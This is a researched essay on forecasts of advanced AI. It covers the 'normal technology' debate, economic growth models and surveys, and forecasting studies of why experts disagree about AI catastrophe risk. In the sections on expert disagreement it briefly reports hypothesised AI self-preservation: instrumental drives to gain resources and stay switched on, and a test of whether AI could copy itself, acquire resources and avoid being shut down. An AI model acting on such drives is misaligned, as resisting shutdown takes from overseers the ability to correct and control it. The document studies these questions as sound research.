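The most important reply to the argument from electrification is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of redesigning a workplace around itself. It can rewrite a company's old software, connect systems that don't work together and teach the staff how to use the result. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar point about self-improvement, noting that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI (2026) that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects.

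*Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests that stronger incentives, from profit and the rivalry between the United States and China, may also speed up adoption. These incentives don't remove the practical obstacles, but governments relax rules more readily when they fear falling behind a rival.

Slow organisations might not need to adapt if new ones replace them. Reis notes that the owners who finally redesigned their factories in the 1920s were often newcomers, or younger managers who had never thought of the old layout as normal. A company run mostly by AI could replace its competitors in a similar way. If it started with 0.1% of a market and doubled its share every year, it would have half the market in about nine years, however long its rivals took to reorganise.

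That could happen in online services, advertising or software. It would be much harder in medicine or banking, where a newcomer needs a licence and the law requires a person who can be held responsible. Established companies would probably also lobby for rules that protect them. If this reply is right, the transformation is more likely to be uneven than uniform, with some industries changing radically while others wait for legislation.

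Superintelligence might make a large difference even if it transformed only a few fields. The atomic bomb changed war and diplomacy within a few years, while farms and schools went on much as before. According to Williams, AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. Attackers can exploit these without waiting for slower sectors, such as hospitals, to reorganise. AI research can also change quickly, because the companies that do it are the first to use the results. Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt that everything will change quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt that the balance of power will. Raising living standards requires progress in most of the economy, whereas a decisive military advantage might require it in only one or two fields.

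### What the two camps agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

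They agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When it automates one task, people move to another, and some other step becomes the bottleneck. They all expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They thought it might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

They also agreed on a good deal of policy. Nobody knows how to make AI reliably share human values, so AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Developers should accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments should build their own expertise. Spreading AI through the economy is generally good. Rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, whichever camp is right about how far it would go.

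Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if somebody built strong AGI and put it to use within ten years, things "would not be normal at all" and their framework would have failed. So the best-known defenders of the small-effect view doubt that something close to superintelligence will come soon, but they don't believe it would make little difference if it did. In their view, nobody can build strong AGI just by working in a laboratory, because it needs experience of the real world, which takes time to gain. If it came gradually by that route, society could adapt.

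That turns much of the dispute about effects into one about timing. The remaining differences were still large:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |
| What would fully automated AI research lead to? | An intelligence explosion | Probably other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data |
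| When will AI stop making simple blunders? | Probably within ten years | Much later |
| Will people keep an advantage at work? | Not after strong AGI | Yes, in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| How important is it to give AI the right values? | Essential for strong AGI | Helpful, but other controls matter too |

Even Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the very long run, as machines have automated most physical ones. They expected people to still have plenty of work, including controlling the AI and deciding how to use it.

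Parts of the statement soon looked outdated. All its authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which is hard to reconcile with this year's mathematical proofs unless mathematics doesn't count as science. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later Kokotajlo told Patel that he expected superintelligence in 2027.

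Narayanan has changed his view much less. In an October interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he still argued that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that society has a road map for dealing with it. He and Kapoor are expanding the argument into a book they plan to publish in 2027.

He has also said, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI's patchy results on office work suggest that no such assistant exists yet, although "fairly general" leaves room for argument. The joint statement quotes a more important concession, in which he and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic,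 which came out four weeks after the interview, show a step in that direction. But people there still did the most important parts of training, so recursive self-improvement, which would count most heavily against their thesis, was not yet complete.

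## How much economic growth do economists expect from advanced AI?

Most economists expect AI to make the economy grow only slightly faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and found that the median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% recently. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, these economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by mid-century.

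Other researchers think growth could exceed 30% a year. The two sides use much the same theory, so their answers depend mainly on how much of the economy's work they assume AI will take over and how much they assume the remaining human work will limit the rest of the economy.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which calculates how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If a bakery makes 5% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5%.

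Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. He estimated that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms would find this worth paying for in about 23% of those cases within ten years. That gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with language models suggested savings of about 27% on labor, and labor makes up just over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14%. The result is

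4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

The share of tasks limits this result more than the savings do. Even if AI did the affected tasks at no cost, TFP would rise by only 4.6% in ten years. The 23% figure is also the easiest input to challenge, because it came from a study of computer vision, and language models may be much cheaper to deploy. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, ten times his figure.

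*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar but fuller model, with results for three scenarios. The table shows the assumptions about 2030 in each scenario and the model's estimates of how much larger GDP would be than without AI.

| Scenario | Share of workers' tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
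| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 32% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's view. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher than they would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in the subject, although the modest scenario would do little to help sell AI.

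Critics of Acemoglu's estimate also object to what it leaves out, especially new kinds of work. Someone in 1890 who valued electricity by what it would save on lamps and steam engines would have missed the refrigerator and the radio. But Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, and new industries usually take longer than that to become a large part of the economy.

The ten-year estimate also leaves out AI that does research. Korinek and colleagues included it and found, to their surprise, that faster research raised labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Laboratories still need people for physical work, and new ideas take time to add up. Without AI, TFP grows by about 1% a year in their model. If research effort doubled overnight, growth would rise to about 2% at first, which would make little difference over four years but a large one over forty. They say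 their figure is probably too low, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Leaving out research is therefore reasonable in a ten-year estimate, but it is a serious omission if someone uses that estimate to predict the rest of the century.

### Weak links

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks, or "weak links", as serious limits on growth. The standard model, from a 2019 paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, assumes that an economy needs many different tasks and that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

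In a simple version, output is the *harmonic mean* of productivity across all tasks, which works like the average speed of a journey. Suppose someone walks ten miles at a steady pace. If she could cross three miles instantly, the journey would take 70% as long, so her average speed would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as high. If she could cross nine miles instantly, her average speed would be only ten times as high, because the last mile would still take as long as before.

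In the same way, if AI makes 30% of tasks free, output rises to at most 1.43 times its old level, and if it makes 90% free, to at most ten times. But these limits assume that the people and machines who used to do the automated tasks now do nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assume that they all move to the remaining tasks, which makes a huge difference:

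| Share of tasks that become free | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

When 90% of tasks are automated, the remaining 10% get ten times as many workers and machines, so output rises tenfold again. In practice, an accountant can't become a good electrician overnight, and some machines can't be used for anything but their original task. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two columns, and closer to the right-hand one when people have decades to retrain.

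Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general formula for the case where nothing moves:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean. Bottlenecks get worse as σ falls and disappear as it approaches 1.

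Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. The effect of making it all free with AI depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. GDP would rise by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider the case where AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, for free. The formula then gives a rise in GDP of about 19% with σ at 0.3 (their draft has 18%) and 50% at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP more than triples.

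The 19% gain from making thinking free seems implausibly small partly because the formula leaves the former thinkers idle. If they could all do other work equally well, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 78%. The value of σ is also uncertain. Economists usually estimate how easily capital can replace labor, which is related to σ but not the same. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. All these estimates come from past economies, in which people still did a large share of the work.

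The historical argument for weak links doesn't depend on σ. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electrification, antibiotics, cars and the internet spread. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a set of equations instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations to solve. AI may be different because it can increasingly make that decision. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but he expects the large gains to come only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

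Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate how long that would take, using a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model stops applying.

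The results depend heavily on the past rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and when. They call this a "heroic measurement". In their baseline, machines have improved at the average task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The model therefore helps explain why growth might accelerate slowly, but its dates deserve little confidence.

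In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the Bayesian Investor blogger agrees with much of the work he heard Jones present, but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

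Their main argument is that AI workers would restart a loop that gradually sped up growth for thousands of years. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Growth stopped speeding up in the late 19th and 20th centuries, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Money can't quickly produce more adults, but it could produce more AI workers.

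If an economy doubles all its workers and machines, including those that do research, its production doubles. Ideas get harder to find, but on the best available estimate, doubling research effort also eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Together, these effects multiply output by 2.5. If the economy reinvests a steady share of this output in more AI workers and machines, the next doubling comes sooner. Doublings would still speed up if some other resource were scarce, as long as doubling workers and machines alone multiplied output by more than 1.6.

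Growth accelerates here, even with returns to research this low, because the economy also keeps building more chips, factories and AI workers. In the self-improvement model with fixed computing power, the same returns would make progress slow down.

Explosive growth might not even need new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. They calculated that growth would exceed 30% if this cost was below

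$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, so the argument only just works. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots, so it applies much better to office work than to plumbing.

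They also argue that partial automation could cause a temporary explosion in growth. If AI took over 90% of tasks and output rose a hundredfold, growth would average more than 30% a year if the change took 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50.

Erdil and Besiroglu then go through the objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. The table gives the main ones.

| Objection | Their reply | Likely to prevent it? |
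|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world | Unlikely |
| Land or energy will run out | People use about a thousandth of the solar power that reaches Earth and build on 1.5% of its habitable land | Unlikely |
| Some tasks will take much longer to automate | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth would come late but fast | Unlikely |
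| AI will be too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of the work | Unlikely |
| Ideas will become too hard to find | Building more AI workers could be enough | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors were small | Unlikely |

Several obstacles can together be likely to prevent explosive growth even if each one alone is unlikely to. If each of these six had an independent 15% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 62%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that some of the objections overlap, so simple multiplication exaggerates the total. But the combined effect of small chances helps explain how they can find every objection weak and still give explosive growth even odds.

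The objection about unreliable AI seems to me stronger than they allow. They acknowledge that explosive growth could fail if people kept a quarter of all tasks and σ was about a third. Their formula then gives an eightfold rise in output, even if every freed worker moves to the remaining tasks. Over 20 years, that is about 11% a year, which would be astonishing but not explosive. Jones and Tonetti use an even lower σ. Both pairs of economists agree that growth could explode if AI could do everything, so they disagree mainly about how long some tasks will still require people.

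### The economists' survey

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Their sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had contacted 4,866 experts, but only 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, but they couldn't correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents.

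Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it today:

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
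| Rapid | AI cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

They then forecast average growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first overall and again assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the medians.

| Group | Overall, late 2020s | Overall, late 2040s | Rapid AI, late 2020s | Rapid AI, late 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
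| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5% growth is optimistic, since official and private forecasters mostly expect about 2% in the medium term and less later, as the population ages. Growth of 3.5% would be close to the 4.1% a year of the postwar boom, when the population was growing faster. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed around 10 million of the lost jobs to AI.

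There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be above 8.4%. They also found that the economists' long-run forecasts differed more because of disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because of disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Many of these experts would therefore still disagree about growth even if they all agreed on a date for human-level AI.

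### Why does even rapid AI bring modest growth?

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an aging population and falling immigration. Some thought mass unemployment or social unrest could reduce output.

A simpler explanation for the late 2020s is that the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, while the growth forecast covers the five years before then. Most of that growth would happen before the most capable systems existed, so we can learn little about their effect from the 3.3% forecast.

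The forecast for the late 2040s is harder to explain. By then, under the rapid scenario, firms would have had at least 15 years to use machines that match people at most work for the same price. Yet Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in 2050 would be only 25% larger under this scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives roughly the same gain for cognitive work alone, while the scenario also includes robots that can work in any factory. A gain this small implies either that firms leave most of these machines unused for decades or that the few remaining human tasks are very severe bottlenecks. Either is possible, but each is a much stronger claim than that new technologies spread slowly.

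The wording of the question may also hide some of the effect, because respondents gave growth rates for two five-year periods separated by 15 years. Someone who expected a boom in the 2030s and then a return to ordinary growth could have answered 3.5% for the late 2040s and still expected the economy to be several times larger by then. For their figure of 25%, Karger and colleagues assumed that growth changes smoothly between the two periods, which rules out such a boom.

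GDP also leaves out many of the things people care about, so someone could accept the economists' forecasts and still expect AI to change human life enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees that growth will probably stay modest for a while. But it suggests that better health could matter more than extra output if AI-based research gave people now alive several more decades of healthy life.

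### Use, jobs and output in 2026

So far, AI's effect on the whole economy has been too small to measure clearly. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and in December 2026 *Fortune* reported that the share had risen to about a quarter, based on Census Bureau figures. Most of these firms use it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of workers' tasks and that people used it in about a tenth of those cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. If AI made people 35% more productive at those tasks, total output would rise by about 0.5%, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide.

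AI's weak effect on growth so far is poor evidence about its future effect. Korinek and colleagues point out that it is consistent both with AI never mattering much and with a much larger change having only just begun. Their three scenarios hardly differ before 2027.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19%, though they found no widespread job losses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand, may explain at least part of the decline. Other researchers found that the overall mix of occupations in America had barely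 changed and that wages in the most exposed industries had not fallen.

The *New York Times* reporter Ben Casselman wrote that most economists still see little evidence of disruption from AI but are starting to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

Programming, where AI has advanced furthest into everyday work, offers the clearest example of a weak link. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code is only part of producing software, since someone also has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

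The harmonic mean gives a rough estimate of how much of the work isn't coding. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding must have been about 36% of the work. Even if AI then wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56% in total. To get more than that, AI would have to speed up the other 64%, or programmers would have to spend the saved time on it.

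## Why do well-informed experts still disagree?

Failure to listen to each other properly doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides disagree, according to two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. Both studies were about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, not whether superintelligence will arrive, but they are among the most careful attempts to find out where the disagreement comes from.

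The first was a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The two groups largely agreed about global warming, for which there is plenty of data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they disagreed about things that have never happened, such as engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI.

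Critics replied that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, and that few of them could make the case for AI risk well. So the institute ran a second, more intensive study.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

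For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read, debated online and met in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
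| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Some participants still felt misunderstood, but misunderstanding can't explain a gap this large. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of the scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

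### Do skeptics know the arguments?

People who volunteer for weeks of debate aren't typical, and many AI researchers may never have encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that we can always switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

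Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would try to do some of the same things, such as gain resources and stay switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better people knew it, the less likely they were to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

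The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). Some of the other differences look larger. Of the people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know about it.

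Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but a correlation between unfamiliarity and skepticism can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, and they had presumably joined it because they were worried. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably think better of astrology than most people do, but learning the term wouldn't change astronomers' minds.

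The survey included a more direct test. Respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views either. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why well-informed people disagree, though it may explain why some researchers have no settled view.

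### The search for a deciding question

People who disagree about 2100 might still agree on what to watch for before then. Rosenberg and colleagues worked with their participants to come up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events by 2030 that should change people's minds, and collected forecasts on the most promising.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The study illustrates the question's effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Combining their forecasts gives the discovery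 a 22% chance, so on average the answer would shrink the gap of almost 23 points by only about one point.

Experts still disagree partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also expect to become much more worried. If she saw a one-in-five chance of later raising her estimate to 1%, her estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%.

Several popular topics made little or no difference to the forecasts. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if American economic growth had averaged more than 4% a year until 2030. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. If it did, the skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, almost exactly where they ended the study. So this year's proofs, though impressive, wouldn't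 have settled their disagreement.

The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group's median estimate would have fallen to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers had halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said it would make no difference. They would have learned more if other superforecasters had become worried.

Sometimes the participants disagreed about which way the evidence pointed. Ten said a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

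These conditional forecasts are shaky. The concerned participants estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed people in two increasingly deadly incidents. Their median estimate rose to 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but fell to 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it.

### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about what follows

The two groups hardly differed on whether very capable AI will arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. This isn't quite superintelligence, but it shows that skeptics about the danger can still be confident that AI will become very capable.

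The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen next. The median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Some skeptics thought that the last few percent of tasks would need people for a long time, or that robots would lag far behind software. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

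Over a much longer period, the groups' fears look surprisingly similar. The table shows the probability they gave to a broader set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

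The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the table mixes extinction with outcomes people could recover from. Even so, much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous seems to be about when it will become dangerous.

A small 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute separated speed from effects more clearly. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, so that two years brought as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so observing that result would remove most of the two groups' disagreement about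 speed.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the effects of AI than about its timing. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance of more than 18%. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were less sure of that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes. Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, but the much larger survey of economists also found more disagreement about what capable AI would do than about how soon it would come.

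Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts, which is easy to miss when they are divided into two camps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that the total variation comes about equally from disagreement between experts and from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with either 10% or 20% of work hours in 2030, another thinks either 20% or 30%, and each considers their two numbers equally likely. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 50 for all four numbers together. Each expert's own uncertainty has a variance of 25, and the other 25 comes from the difference between their averages, 15% and 25%. If the two talked until their averages matched, the combined spread, measured by the standard deviation, would shrink by only about 30%.

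### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements came from broader assumptions about the world rather than from views about AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. The concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. They started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans spread across the continents.

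Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the others thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

An expert's estimate of AI risk can depend almost entirely on whether they assume that catastrophe or survival requires several things to happen. Suppose five events are independent and each is 60% likely, so the chance that all five happen is about 8%. The risk is about 8% if these are failures that must all occur for AI to cause a catastrophe, but about 92% if they are successes that must all occur for humanity to survive. The skeptics mostly reasoned the first way and the concerned group the second, and neither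 is obviously correct.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't go on disagreeing if they begin with the same assumptions, and each knows what the other has concluded and that both are rational. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful that real people begin with the same assumptions.

Suppose Emil thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will remake society by 2060, and Faye thinks there is a 1% chance. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will do this as if it won't. Emil should go up to 91% and Faye to 9%, which leaves them further apart even though both have reasoned correctly. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring them to 99% and 50%. Enough evidence would make them agree, but only if they interpreted it the same way, and the forecasters couldn't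 do that even for explosive growth.

Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters in the 2022 tournament may also have disagreed because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the forecasts would also make sense if the danger really did lie decades ahead. Skeptics could be looking for confirmation too, since their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked any sooner.

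### Companies, universities and temperament

Interviews by Field and colleagues in 2025 suggest that where experts work affects their views. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of AI self-improvement, so the split wasn't over whether it could happen.

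Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said people inside the laboratories had watched progress overcome one objection after another. A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Others said an academic who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot or losing funding, while company leaders encouraged such conversations. Interviewees also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have to impress investors.

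All of this could be true at once. People who used to work at the companies might help to separate the causes, since they have seen the inside but no longer work there. The study included only four of them, and their views were mixed. (Some may also still own shares.)

Academic discipline seems to matter less than one might expect. Although economists and computer scientists ask different questions, their forecasts seldom differed significantly in LEAP's first three waves. Social circles may matter more. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has worried about AI for years, and it may have persuaded the specialists or attracted people who were already worried.

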